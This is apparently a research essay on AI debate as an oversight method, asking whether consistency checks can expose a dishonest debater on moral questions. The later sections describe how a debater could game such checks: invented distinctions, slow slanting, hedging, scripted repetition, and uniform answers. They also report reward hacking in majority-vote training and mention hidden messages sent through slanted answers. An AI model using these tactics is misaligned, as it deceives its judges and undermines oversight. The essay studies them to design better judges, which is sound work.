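The debater could reject Dominance Addition by saying that a life improves the world only if it is above some critical level, such as 5. The value of a population is then found by subtracting 5 from each person's level and adding up the results. Adding 100 people at level 4 lowers the total by 100, while adding one person at level −10 lowers it by only 15. It would therefore be better to add one person who suffers than 100 people whose lives are worth living. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*,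 calls this the Sadistic Conclusion.

A theory by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng has the same problem. It multiplies average welfare by a number that rises with the population, but by less for each added person. In Arrhenius's example, the number is 1.9 for two people and 2.71 for three. If the population starts as one person with welfare 100, adding a person at −1 gives 1.9 × 49.5, or about 94. Adding two people at 1 gives 2.71 × 34, or about 92, so the theory again favors adding the unhappy person.

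Rejecting Inequality Aversion means saying that no number of gains to the worst-off could make up for certain losses to the best-off. Thomas finds this hard to believe if we can get from any level to any other by a limited number of small steps. The debater could also deny that "at least as good as" is transitive, but then it could no longer reliably rank three or more options.

Finally, the debater could accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Several philosophers do, although Baker (2024) notes that many still believe we must avoid it. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, Arrhenius (2011) therefore looked for a theorem that would also trouble people who accept it. He used five conditions, one of which rules out the Very Repugnant Conclusion, where the larger population also includes any number of people in terrible suffering. Thomas found a mistake in the proof but proved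 a slightly weaker version.

These theorems apply to the opponent and the judge as much as to the debater. If only one side has to answer the four questions, that side will look confused or extreme, whatever the merits of its case. The judge should at least put the same questions to both sides. The problem may also extend beyond population ethics. Brand Ballard (2003), in *Consistency, common morality, and reflective equilibrium*, considers the possibility that ordinary morality is inconsistent. If it is, a debater that reports ordinary moral beliefs accurately will fail a thorough enough check.

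### The advantage of having one principle

The second theorem is not a problem for a debater that simply adds up welfare, because it accepts all three conditions and the Repugnant Conclusion. Every copy of the debater can work out the same answers from the same formula.

Pluralists, who think there are several basic moral principles, have a harder time. The philosopher W. D. Ross held that we have various duties, such as keeping promises and showing gratitude, and that no exceptionless rule tells us what to do when they conflict. Berker says such views are appealing because they cover more of morality than a single principle could, while leaving a role for judgment.

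An opponent can exploit this role for judgment. Suppose the opponent asks copies of a pluralist debater whether to break a promise to help an injured stranger, and varies the importance of the promise and the severity of the injury. At some point the verdict has to switch, but copies that weigh the two by judgment won't all switch at the same point. One copy might say to break an important promise for a stranger with a sprained ankle, while another says to keep a trivial promise and leave a stranger with a broken leg waiting. The opponent can present these two answers to the judge as a violation. A debater with seven basic duties has 21 pairs that can conflict in this way, while a debater with one precise formula has none.

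A debater with one principle is not necessarily closer to the truth. Conflicts between values can also cause problems that better judgment wouldn't fix. Cowen (1996) proved that no way of ranking outcomes satisfies all four of his conditions, including value pluralism. The simplest way to escape the theorem is to care about only one value, so a strict consistency rule gives debaters a reason to do that whether or not it is correct.

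The judge could reduce this bias by marking debaters down for unwelcome results as well as for contradictions. The debater that adds up welfare would then lose marks for accepting the Repugnant Conclusion, and for saying that a surgeon may kill one patient to save five if nobody would ever find out. Pluralists hold several principles largely to avoid such results. However, the judge's own convictions decide which results are unwelcome, and those convictions may be what a good debate should correct.

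### Distinctions invented to escape

Moral pluralists can always add another principle to explain why they judge two similar cases differently, and dishonest debaters can do the same. Any two cases differ in some way, so a debater can always pick out a difference and claim that it is morally relevant. Making this claim takes one sentence, but to challenge it the opponent has to construct a new case and persuade the judge that it is a fair test. If the number of rounds is limited, the debate may end before the opponent can answer every distinction.

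Common-law courts have long faced a similar problem. A court can avoid following a precedent by adding a condition to the precedent's rule, as long as the narrower rule still supports the earlier decision. This requirement would hardly restrain a dishonest debater, who could pick any condition that is true of the earlier case and false of the new one.

The opponent can guard against this by asking copies of the debater about their principles first, as in the deer example. If none of them mentions distance, and the debater appeals to it only after seeing the pond case, the judge has reason to be suspicious. The debater may still be honest, because people often don't notice that a feature matters until they see a case where it changes the verdict.

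The opponent can also look for a case where the distinction hurts the debater's own side. If distance weakens our duty to save people, it might also weaken a company's duty not to sell dangerous products abroad. A debater that relies on the distinction should either apply it there or explain why it doesn't apply. The judge can also ask why a feature such as distance matters, though a persuasive debater will probably have an answer ready.

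### Declaring a conflict

An honest debater that believes four incompatible claims could say so instead of pretending to have given one up. The judge would then know that at least one of the claims is false and that the debater doesn't know which.

A debater can say this without contradiction by using probabilities. In the theorem above, the three conditions and the claim that the Repugnant Conclusion is false cannot all be true, so the debater's probabilities for these four claims can add up to at most 300%. It might give 99% to Egalitarian Dominance, 75% to Dominance Addition, 66% to Inequality Aversion and 60% to the claim that the Repugnant Conclusion is false. These add up to exactly 300%, so the debater can consider each claim more likely true than false and stay within the limit. A debater that gave 90% to each would exceed it, with a total of 360%. If the debater also doubts transitivity,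 then transitivity becomes a fifth claim and the limit rises to 400%.

If a debater could declare a conflict whenever it got caught, no contradiction would count against it. The judge could instead accept only the conflicts that separate copies of the debater declare when the opponent first asks about the principles. The debater would also have to stop treating the disputed claims as settled. In a debate about whether a government should pay people to have more children, for example, a debater that gives Dominance Addition a 75% chance of being true couldn't argue as if extra people with good lives could never make things worse.

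The judge still has to choose a winner. If both debaters declare the same conflict, it favors neither, and the judge can decide based on the arguments that don't depend on it. But sometimes the whole question depends on the conflict, as it might with a choice between a small, prosperous population and a vast, poor one. The most accurate verdict may then be that neither side has established its answer. The basic debate game doesn't allow that verdict, so designers would have to add it.

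## Holding a debater to earlier commitments

A debater under pressure may take back something it said earlier. The judge then has to decide whether the debater has learned from a good objection or is only escaping it. To decide, the judge needs rules for which statements go on the record as commitments and how a debater can withdraw them. Philosophers who study argument have worked on such rules since the 1970s.

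### What goes on the record

*Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System* (Walton, 2011) describes and extends a simple dialogue system that the philosopher Charles Hamblin designed in 1970. Two speakers take turns, and each has a list of commitments that both can see. When a speaker makes a statement or agrees to one the other speaker has made, it goes on their list, along with anything that clearly follows from what they have said or accepted.

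Speakers are committed to what they say, even if they don't believe it. This notion of commitment suits AI debate because a judge can read what a debater said but can't see what it believes.

For example, the debater that said a volunteer's consent is always enough to justify a risky medical trial was also committed to approving such trials on prisoners who consent, even though it never mentioned prisoners. The judge has to decide which implications count as commitments. Without the word "clearly", a debater that contradicted itself once would be committed to everything, because in standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction.

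Hamblin's speakers can also question each other. If one asks "Why A?", the other must stand by A, withdraw it or give a reason for it. If a speaker is committed to both A and its opposite, the other can require the speaker to withdraw one of them.

Hamblin let speakers withdraw statements without penalty. Walton (1993), in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, points out that a speaker could then answer "no commitment" to every question. But banning withdrawals would be no better. Krabbe (1999), in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, argues that a discussion can succeed only if one side gives up its claim or the other gives up its doubts. In a 1995 book, Walton and Krabbe developed rules that allow withdrawals but penalize them.

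### The price of a withdrawal

These rules distinguish assertions from concessions. Speakers must defend their assertions if asked. They don't have to defend a concession, but the other side can use it in an argument.

Suppose a debater argues that a hospital may run a risky vaccine trial, because consent is always enough and the volunteers have consented. It cites their signed consent forms as evidence. The opponent brings up prisoners who consented in return for early release, and the debater withdraws its claim that consent is always enough.

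Under Walton and Krabbe's rules, the debater doesn't have to justify withdrawing the claim, because doing so weakens its own position. But the volunteers' consent supported the conclusion only in combination with that claim, so the consent and the signed forms that supported it also come off the record. The conclusion stays on the record, but the debater needs a new argument for it. If the debater withdraws the conclusion too, it loses the debate.

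The rule applies only to reasons that depend on each other. If the debater had argued separately that the vaccine would save thousands of lives, that argument would be unaffected. This helps answer one of bhauth's questions, whether changing an assumption behind five arguments counts as one inconsistency or five. On a commitment record, the change is one withdrawal, and the debater loses all five arguments.

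Concessions vary in how easily a speaker can take them back. Krabbe calls a concession a presumption if the speaker can withdraw it only by giving a reason. For example, if two debaters both presume that causing pain is wrong, one that denies this in a particular case has to explain why. Speakers can also agree to treat some claims as fixed for the whole discussion, and anyone who then rejects one of these claims has abandoned the discussion.

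A speaker who accepts all the premises of an argument must either accept its conclusion or withdraw a premise, which they may need for their own case. Suppose the opponent argues that the trial is wrong because the payment puts pressure on poor volunteers. The debater could deny that people find the payment hard to refuse, but it may have said earlier that the payment was high enough to attract plenty of volunteers.

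Sometimes the speakers disagree about whether a commitment follows from an earlier claim. The debater might insist, for example, that its claim about consent never covered prisoners. Walton and Krabbe let the opponent demand a smaller, stricter debate on that point, in which nobody may withdraw anything. If the debater loses, it must concede the point, and it can retract that concession later only by giving up one of the claims that led to it.

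Walton also discusses hidden commitments, which we infer from a person's conduct or what they have said elsewhere. In one of his examples, Smith often tells his wife that family comes before work, then stays in a business meeting when their daughter falls ill at day care. His wife can reasonably ask whether he meant what he said. In some of Walton's formal games, when a player denies a hidden commitment, it moves to their open list, where the other player can use it.

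An opponent mostly has to guess at a human debater's hidden commitments, but can question copies of an AI debater before the debate and record their answers.

### Telling a change of mind from a convenient switch

When the opponent brings up the prisoners, the debater could say it was wrong about consent, because the prisoners were not really free to refuse, and that these volunteers are. Or it could say that consent was never sufficient by itself. Both replies leave it in roughly the same position, but with the second it avoids being penalized for its mistake.

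A judge could accept a withdrawal if the debater does four things:

1. It identifies the statement it is withdrawing.
2. It names an argument or case that came up after it made the statement, and explains why this defeats it.
3. It gives up the reasons that depended on the statement.
4. It keeps to its new position for the rest of the debate, even where this hurts its own side, unless it withdraws that position in the same way.

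Otherwise the old statement stays on the record and the opponent can argue from it. *Nevermind* (Bussière-Caraes, Incurvati and colleagues, 2024) fits this rule, since it describes a retraction as a proposal to return the conversation to an earlier state, and the other speakers can reject that proposal.

The second requirement is stricter than Walton and Krabbe's rules, which let speakers give up an assertion without giving a reason. The judge could waive the requirement for a debater that only withdraws a claim, but a debater that replaces its claim with a more useful one should have to explain the change.

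However, explanations are easy to produce. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, asked pairs of models to judge who was at fault in 1,000 disputed posts from a Reddit forum on personal conflicts. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and none had a side to defend. If two models disagreed, each read the other's explanation and answered again, for up to four rounds. They were told to change their verdict if necessary, but not just to agree.

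GPT changed its verdict on 3.1% of posts when paired with Claude and on 0.6% when paired with Gemini. When paired with GPT, Claude changed its verdict on 28.2% of posts and Gemini on 41.2%. These figures include posts on which the models agreed immediately. On posts where GPT and Claude initially disagreed, Claude changed its verdict about 83% of the time and GPT about 9%.

GPT would therefore pass most checks against its earlier statements, but this firmness depended on the format and the instructions. When the two models answered at the same time, they agreed in the first round on 66% of posts. They agreed on nearly 90% when GPT answered second and could see Claude's verdict, but on only about 40% when Claude answered second. After the researchers asked the models to balance agreement against correctness, GPT revised its verdicts five times as often when paired with Claude.

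Models that gave in also tended to adopt the other model's reasons. Sachdeva and van Nuenen used another model to list the values, such as personal autonomy or empathy, in each explanation. The overlap between the two models' values grew by 30% to 60% in discussions that began with disagreement and ended in agreement, and by 6% to 17% in those that never reached agreement. A model that switches sides will therefore usually have a reason to offer, whether or not that reason persuaded it. The researchers ran each discussion only once, and newer models may behave differently.

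The opponent can test the debater's stated reason for dropping the claim by describing the prisoners to a copy of the debater that has no side to defend. If the copy still says consent is always enough, the debater probably had another motive. The judge can also watch whether the debater keeps to its new position, which is harder to fake than an explanation.

### Whose commitments are they?

In AI debate, developers often use one model for both sides, so the model might defend a vaccine trial in one debate and oppose it in the next. A single record of its commitments across both debates would show a contradiction as soon as the model stated its second position, even though it was only following instructions.

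The simplest solution is to start a new record for each debate. This is fair to both sides, but it can't detect a debater that changes its principles to suit the judge. In the 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues, models often sided with the judge they expected. The instructions told debaters to stay consistent and said they were "not allowed to concede or abandon" their stance. A debater that obeyed could not admit that its main claim was wrong, so its consistency was no evidence that it believed what it said.

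Developers could instead keep one record for each assigned role, covering every debate in which the model defends the same side of the same question. This would catch a debater that, in defending the trial, told one judge that consent is decisive and another that it hardly counts. But people often reach the same moral verdict from incompatible premises. One person might approve of the trial because it will save lives, and another because adults may take risks with their own bodies, whatever the benefits. A record for the whole role would hold the debater to whichever argument it used first, which would discourage it from trying a better one during training.

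Developers could instead hold the model to the view it had before anyone assigned it a side. To measure such views, Carro and colleagues asked each of four models every question five times, recorded the most common answer, and checked whether it stayed the same when the question was paraphrased. The models seldom changed their answers when asked the same question again. Each averaged between 0.01 and 0.02 on a scale from 0 (identical answers every time) to about 1.1 (an even split between two stances and a refusal to choose). But more than half of the questions failed the paraphrase test, so this method would leave many moral disputes without a prior view to enforce.

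Holding a debater to its earlier views also conflicts with the design of debate. If both debaters are copies of one model, they start with the same view, and one of them has to argue against it. Penalizing that debater for disagreeing with itself would decide the debate in the other's favor before it began.

A model's prior view could still be useful evidence for the judge. Carro and colleagues suggest telling human judges that models are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe. But in their experiments, this advantage may have come partly from the AI judge, which usually chose the same answer whoever was arguing. If the judge shared the debaters' prior views, it would have favored arguments for those views anyway.

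One compromise would hold the debater to its verdict and arguments within a single debate, and treat the model's earlier answers about general principles as presumptions. Before assigning sides, the organizers would ask copies of the model whether consent is always enough and whether people under financial pressure can consent freely. The debater could later argue against these answers only if it gave a reason. The verdict on the trial itself would be exempt from this requirement, because the organizers choose which side each debater defends. Similarly, lawyers may defend a client they think is guilty but may not present evidence they know to be false.

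This division is less clear in ethics, because a debater may have to deny a principle the model accepts to defend its assigned verdict. The compromise therefore disadvantages the side the model disbelieves. This makes the judge's decisions more accurate only if the model's prior views are usually right.

### Small shifts over many rounds

A debater can also move away from a commitment so gradually that no two statements contradict each other. Suppose it promises to give equal weight to the interests of patients and researchers, then answers 40 practical questions about the trial, leaning slightly toward the researchers each time but never enough to make a single answer look unreasonable.

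Holland and colleagues study a mathematical version of this problem, in which a debater shifts its predictions of human ratings by less than the judge's tolerance for error. If the tolerance were 4 percentage points, the debater could shift every prediction by just under 1 point in the same direction and still win about as often. The proofs use a much smaller tolerance, at most a sixth of a point.

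In the model, the amount of unrelated information these shifts reveal grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds and the square of the shift, until there is nothing left to reveal. A debater who halves the shift needs about four times as many rounds to reveal the same amount.

The sliding-window check averages the errors over a fixed number of recent rounds, so the opponent can raise a challenge whenever a slant builds up. Averaging over many rounds partly cancels random errors but not a steady slant, so the judge can apply a stricter tolerance to the average, equal to the original tolerance divided by the square root of the number of rounds. Over 256 rounds, a tolerance of 4 points becomes 4/16, or 0.25 points. Holland and colleagues prove that a window of this length reliably exposes a steady slant of 1 point or more.

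The judge needs human ratings for all 256 rounds, and more ratings per round, because each additional round is another chance for an unlucky sample. According to the formulas in the proof, this challenge takes about 560 times as many ratings as a challenge to one round. Reliably catching a slant of 0.1 points would take a window of 25,600 rounds, so some slants will be too small to catch in a debate of any realistic length.

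The proof covers only slants that always point the same way. A debater that shifted its predictions up in half the rounds and down in the other half could have an average error of zero and still send a message to anyone who knew the pattern. Holland and colleagues analyzed a mathematical model and did not test the check on AI debaters.

To use the check in a moral dispute, the judge also needs a neutral standard. Holland and colleagues use human ratings, but people may share the debater's bias toward researchers. The judge could instead compare the debater's 40 answers with those that copies of the model gave before being assigned a side. This would show whether the debater had drifted from the model's own view, but not whether that view was fair.

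### Liars who keep their story straight

All these methods treat consistency as a good sign, as people tend to do with each other. According to *Does testimonial inconsistency indicate memory inaccuracy and deception?*, inconsistency is the reason people most often give for disbelieving someone, and lawyers often use it to attack a witness. But a good liar may stay consistent by repeating what they said before.

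Granhag, Strömwall and Jonsson compared ten pairs of people who told the truth about an alibi with ten pairs who invented one, interviewing each person twice. Lying partners agreed with each other more than truthful partners did, and individual liars were as consistent over time as individual truth-tellers. Truth-tellers also added more details. The researchers attribute these results to liars repeating a prepared story, while truthful people reconstruct the event from memory, which varies each time.

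The sample was small, but later research supports the same conclusion. *What does consistency reveal about credibility?* combines 52 studies with about 4,370 participants. Liars contradicted themselves within a single statement slightly more often than truth-tellers, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but this result was fragile and came mostly from rare, outright contradictions. The evidence strongly favored no difference between the two groups in consistency from one statement to the next.

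*The inconsistent suspect*, by Vredeveldt, van Koppen and Granhag, reviews research on both kinds of comparison, and on comparing the statements of several suspects and comparing a statement with the evidence. Checking a statement against the evidence can expose a liar whose story never changes in a factual dispute, but a moral dispute often has no such evidence to compare with the debater's answers.

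Interviewers can learn more from consistency by choosing their questions carefully. *(In)Consistencies as Cues to Deception*, a doctoral thesis, found that liars try to keep their statements consistent unless interviewers use techniques designed to tell liars from truth-tellers. One technique is to ask questions that liars haven't prepared for. In research by the psychologist Aldert Vrij and colleagues, pairs of liars contradicted each other more on unexpected questions than on expected ones. For example, two people with a false alibi may agree about what they supposedly ate at a restaurant but not about where the other customers sat. Interviewers can also ask for familiar information in an unfamiliar form, such as a drawing of the room.

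An AI debater can repeat a story even more easily than a human liar can, because it can read the transcript before every answer. Agreement with its earlier statements is therefore weak evidence of honesty. Separate copies that haven't seen the later debate can't coordinate as easily, like suspects questioned in different rooms, but they can still agree on any answer that follows from a shared script. The opponent should therefore ask about consequences the script doesn't cover. For example, copies that all say consent is enough might disagree about whether a volunteer who has taken the payment may leave the trial halfway through.

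A truthful suspect can answer an unexpected question by remembering what happened, but an honest debater answering a moral question has no event to remember. It may have to form a view on the spot, so its copies could reasonably disagree. As with rewordings, the judge should give more weight to a contradiction if the debater had claimed to be certain or if its main argument depends on the answer.

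The judge should be lenient about variations that honest speakers also produce. A debater that first requires "consent" and later specifies "consent without pressure" may only be filling in a detail. The judge should penalize a debater much less for openly withdrawing its first claim and accepting that this weakens its case than for denying that it ever made the claim. A judge who penalized every variation would favor debaters that memorize a short answer and repeat it.

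## Penalties for inconsistency and how a debater can get around them

A debater that contradicts itself can lose the whole debate, lose a few points, or face no penalty except that the judge may trust it less. The best choice depends mostly on how often the checks catch wrong debaters and how often they catch honest ones. Any penalty also gives debaters a reason to look for ways to pass the checks without being right.

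### Three penalties

Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a newspaper should publish a candidate's leaked medical records. One says it should, because voters are entitled to know about a candidate's health. A separate copy of that debater, asked about a rival candidate with the same illness, says the newspaper should keep the records private. The debater can't name a relevant difference between the candidates.

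Under the harshest rule, a debater loses as soon as it is caught contradicting itself, however persuasive it is. But a single false alarm can then decide the debate, and a slip on a minor point is punished as heavily as a contradiction at the center of the case. A debater that contradicts itself ten times also has no reason to cut this to five, because it would still lose. Barnes and colleagues had the same worry about judges who reward only perfect honesty.

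The judge could instead deduct points in proportion to the number and size of the contradictions, so that small improvements reduce the penalty. Besides the arbitrage score, Paleka and colleagues propose a measure that allows for random variation between answers. They imagine a forecaster that has a perfectly consistent picture of the future but estimates each probability from a limited number of random samples, and they measure how many standard deviations the real answers are from what this forecaster would give. A judge could apply the same idea to moral verdicts by penalizing a debater only for disagreement between its copies beyond what they show when they all answer an identical question.

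The right penalty is hard to set. If a win is worth 100 points and the penalty for a contradiction is 5, a debater gains from any contradiction that raises its chance of winning by more than 5 percentage points.

The mildest option is to show the contradiction to the judge and let the judge decide how much it matters. A sensible judge will dismiss false alarms and ignore trivial slips. However, this leaves the decision to the person the debater is good at persuading.

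### A worked example

A model with invented numbers illustrates how much the outcome depends on the error rates. A wrong debater faces an honest one who is right. The wrong debater is more persuasive and would win 65% of debates without checks. Each debater answers five questions, and each question has an independent chance of exposing a contradiction. If the questions expose only one debater, that debater loses. Otherwise, the judge decides as usual and the wrong debater wins 65% of the time.

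Suppose each question catches the wrong debater with probability 0.20 and the honest one with probability 0.03. The wrong debater gets through all five with probability 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, so the chance of catching it at least once is w ≈ 0.67. For the honest debater, the chance is h = 1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.14. The wrong debater then wins with probability

h(1 − w) + 0.65 × [wh + (1 − w)(1 − h)].

The first term covers debates where the questions catch only the honest debater, and the second covers those where they catch both or neither. The total is about 29%. The table compares this, in rounded percentages, with the results for two other pairs of rates.

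| Chance per question of catching the wrong / honest debater | Only the wrong debater caught | Only the honest debater caught | Both or neither caught | Wrong debater wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 / 0.03 | 58% | 5% | 38% | 29% |
| 0.03 / 0.03 | 12% | 12% | 76% | 61% |
| 0.03 / 0.20 | 5% | 58% | 38% | 82% |

If the debater defending the wrong side usually fails the consistency questions, it loses more than half of all debates for that reason, and its persuasiveness matters only in the rest.

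When both rates are 0.03, the questions settle about a quarter of debates, but no more reliably than a coin toss. The wrong debater's overall win rate still falls from 65% to 61%, because it wins only half of the debates settled this way, compared with 65% of those the judge decides. The penalty therefore helps the honest debater slightly without providing any evidence about who is right.

When most of the inconsistencies the questions reveal are the honest debater's, penalizing inconsistency is worse than having no checks. This could happen if the honest debater weighs several principles and works out each answer from scratch, while the debater defending the wrong answer applies a single formula or repeats a prepared script.

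The questions also need to differ from one another. If the five were so similar that a debater would either pass them all or fail them all, the wrong debater would win 53% of debates instead of 29% at the rates of 0.20 and 0.03.

Asking more questions helps at first. At the same rates, the wrong debater wins 23% of debates with ten questions but 51% with 50. With 50 questions, the honest debater is caught in an inconsistency at least once in 78% of debates, and the wrong debater almost always is. When both are caught, the outcome again depends on who is more persuasive.

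Counting contradictions solves this problem only if the wrong debater contradicts itself more often than the right one. In that case, if the debater with more contradictions loses and the judge decides only ties, the wrong debater wins less than 1% of debates with 50 questions. If the two debaters' contradiction rates are swapped, the wrong debater wins more than 99%, because a long count amplifies any difference between the debaters, including one that has nothing to do with truth.

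Showing contradictions to the judge weakens the penalty's effect, whichever debater it helps. Suppose each debater caught in a contradiction gets one chance to explain it, and the wrong debater succeeds half the time while the honest one succeeds four times in five, because most of its contradictions are false alarms. With five questions, the wrong debater's win rate rises from 29% to 44% where the checks favored the honest side. Where they favored the wrong side, it falls from 82% to 65%, the same as without any checks. Showing the contradiction is therefore the safest choice when nobody knows which debater the questions are more likely to catch.

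To measure the rates, developers would have to know which debaters were wrong, and in a moral dispute they usually don't. They could estimate the rates from debates about history or physics, where they know the answers, but the rates in ethics might be quite different.

### False alarms

False alarms raise the honest debater's contradiction rate. Some come from random variation between copies, and requiring the opponent to reproduce each contradiction with fresh copies before it counts can remove most of these. A chance disagreement that occurs 3% of the time will occur twice in a row only 0.09% of the time, while a debater with two settled but incompatible views will contradict itself again. In the five-question example, this retest lowers the wrong debater's win rate from 29% to 22% if all of its contradictions come from settled views and all of the honest debater's come from chance.

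Retesting doesn't help if the check is faulty, because it will produce the same false alarm again. Fluri and colleagues inspected their reworded questions by hand but say they may have missed some pairs that could describe different events. They also expect that as models improve and real violations become rare, testers may need looser rules, which raise more false alarms.

As debaters become more consistent, a larger share of the contradictions they are charged with are false. Suppose 2% of question sets are faulty and make compatible answers look contradictory. If a debater really contradicts itself on another 20% of sets, one charge in eleven is false, but if it does so on only 1%, two in three are. A penalty that worked well on clumsy debaters could therefore punish skilled ones mainly for mistakes in the checks.

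### Saying as little as possible

The easiest way for a debater to avoid contradicting itself is to commit to very little. Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, tested small language models for this using 204 logic problems, each with some premises and a possible conclusion. They asked each model whether the premises prove the conclusion and, separately, whether the premises prove its opposite. Since the premises can't prove both, the model's probabilities of answering "yes" should add up to no more than 1, and any excess is a violation. The sum is the commitment score, which is low when a model is unlikely to answer "yes" to either question.

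Of the four models in the main test, Qwen2.5-3B had the smallest average violation, 0.025, so it would rank first on consistency alone. But it took a side in only 7.4% of problems. TinyLlama took a side in 79.4% of problems and violated the rule in every one.

Mohammad and Hasan scored only the answers "yes" and "no", and Qwen gave "yes" an average probability of about 6%. What they describe as abstaining was in effect a confident denial that the premises proved anything. That answer is correct when the premises leave the matter open, as they did in 62 of the problems, but Qwen gave it more than 90% of the time both in those problems and in the others. Its consistency may therefore come partly from the preference for "no" that other researchers have found in moral questions.

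One concern is that training could teach larger models to hedge if it penalizes contradictions but not silence. Qwen's 1.5-billion-parameter model took a side in 30.9% of problems, four times as often as its 3-billion-parameter model. But none of these models had been trained with a consistency penalty, so the concern is a plausible guess about what such training would do.

A debater has to defend its assigned answer, but it can hedge on every other question. The debater in the newspaper case could argue for publishing this politician's records, then tell every questioner that other cases depend on the balance between privacy and the public interest. That answer is consistent with any verdict about another candidate. If hedging lowered the wrong debater's chance of exposure from 0.20 to 0.03 per question, its win rate in the worked example would rise from 29% to 61%.

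### Giving the same answer to everything

A debater can also stay consistent by answering every question the same way. Researchers have encountered this problem when training models on questions without the correct answers. In majority-vote training, a model attempts each problem several times and earns a reward for every answer that matches its most common one. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could collect this reward by answering "0" to every math problem.

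Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, observed a model doing almost exactly this. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with majority-vote rewards. Its accuracy rose at first, then collapsed after about 500 training steps. In two later answers they print, one about a sugar solution and one about a rotating object, the reasoning reaches the correct result, but the model gives 0 as its final answer. Since all its attempts agreed on 0, it received the full reward.

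Agreement can also rise faster than accuracy even when the model doesn't settle on a single answer. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition math problems. Its answers converged much faster under majority voting than when the researchers rewarded correct answers. Accuracy stopped improving soon after agreement reached its ceiling. Yang and colleagues then gave less weight to problems on which the model produced very few different answers. Together with a better voting method, this raised average accuracy on three sets of problems from 51.6% to 53.3%. The same remedy would be awkward in a debate, because an honest debater should give the same answer to an easy question every time.

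A forecaster that answers 50% to every question satisfies seven of the ten consistency rules that Paleka and colleagues used. It fails, for example, the rule that the chance of two events both happening equals the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

A debater that calls every act permissible will pass any check that compares rewordings or similar cases. To catch it, the opponent needs cases that deserve different verdicts, such as publishing the medical records with the politician's consent and using them for blackmail. Few people would dispute that these deserve different verdicts, but a debater can easily learn to make an exception for blackmail. The opponent then needs pairs closer to the disputed case, where people disagree more about whether the verdicts should differ.

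Zhang and colleagues look at the reasoning as well as the answer. They divide a model's reasoning into steps and measure which of several candidate answers the model finds most likely after each step. The reward is higher if most steps favor the model's final answer, and lower if the model still favors another answer late in the process. On a set of math problems, a small Llama model trained this way scored 51.2%, compared with 51.8% for one trained with the correct answers. This method should give a low score to a model that reasons its way to one result and then writes 0. But a debater knows its assigned verdict from the beginning and can make every step support it, so the method would reward skilled rationalization.

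### Learning the checks

A debater that knows which rules the judge enforces can learn to satisfy only those rules. Fluri and colleagues found signs of this when they used prompts to make GPT-4 more consistent. They told it to write out the opposite of each forecasting question and then answer both together. Strong violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong violations between rewordings rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. With only 104 sets of rewordings, that is a rise from 13 to 18, which could be due to chance. However, GPT-3.5-turbo changed in the same way, with rewording violations rising from 30.8% to 41.3%. The researchers also told both models to restate each question in a standard form before answering, but this didn't reduce rewording violations in either one.

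Paleka and colleagues went further with ArbitrageForecaster, which takes a model's forecast, generates logically related questions, and collects the model's forecasts for those as well. It then adjusts the forecasts to remove the profit a bettor could make from inconsistencies between them. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules that guided the adjustment, but not on other rules, and they didn't become more accurate.

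Before it answers, a debater could predict the opponent's questions and choose answers that fit together. If two of its views conflict, it has a reason to give up the one the judge finds less persuasive, even if that one is correct.

### When training for consistency improves accuracy

Some models become more accurate when researchers train them only to be consistent. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) describes an experiment with systems that look up documents before answering. The researchers reworded each question several times and rewarded each answer for sharing words with the answers to the other versions. For questions that call for a long explanation, they trained the models without using correct answers. On one such set, ELI5, another model judged 78% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers correct after training, up from 74%. The smaller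 Qwen-2.5-3B improved from 38% to 58%. On a second set, Natural Questions, Llama fell from 61% to 59%.

They also tried the consistency reward on trivia questions with short answers. The share of Qwen's answers that exactly matched the answer key rose from 42.0% to 51.5%, but much of this gain may come from wording. If we count any response that contains the correct answer, the trained model scored 59%, while an untrained version with a few examples in its prompt scored 58%, though only 42% of its answers were exact matches. There is better evidence for combining the consistency reward with a reward for accuracy. By the looser measure, training for accuracy alone gave 60.4%, and training for both gave 68%.

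The researchers suggest that correct answers are easier to reproduce than invented ones. A system that makes up an answer will probably make up a different one when the wording and documents change, whereas several documents may support the same correct answer. Rewarding agreement between answers therefore favors what the documents have in common.

Majority-vote training can also work well even when many of the votes are wrong. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) attribute this to how a model learns from many problems at once. Each problem pushes the model's parameters in some direction, and the parameters move according to the sum of these pushes. Correct votes on different problems push partly in a shared direction. If each wrong vote reflects a mistake peculiar to one problem, the errors push in unrelated directions and largely cancel out. For example, 30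 unrelated pushes of equal size typically add up to about 5.5 (√30) times the size of one, compared with 30 times if they all point the same way.

To test this, Wilson and colleagues reversed some of the correct labels and measured how closely the resulting direction of learning matched the direction under correct labels, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. When they reversed about 20% of the labels at random, the score stayed at 1, within the margin of error. When they chose the same share by response length, it fell to 0.29. With 31% reversed by length, the score was negative, so training would have pushed the model away from correct answers.

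Even under good conditions, training with majority voting improved the model less than training with correct answers. On 500 test problems, the model's most common answer was right 74.7% of the time before training. After 20 training steps, this rose to 77.2% with majority voting and 84.5% with correct answers.

Training length may partly explain the contrast with the model that answered 0. Wilson and colleagues trained for 20 steps on about 5,000 problems from a set of 29,000. The model in the other experiment trained for 846 steps on only 1,024 problems and went through each one about 50 times. Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail when a model revisits the same problems until its errors accumulate, and when the same misconception affects many problems.

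The model's starting ability matters too. Rahman and colleagues found that, at first, only models specialized in mathematics kept their gains from majority voting. A Llama model did so as well after they trained it on worked examples of reasoning. In the document experiment, when the researchers had no correct answers to train on, they penalized the models for drifting far from their original behavior, to prevent them from settling on trivial answers that always agree.

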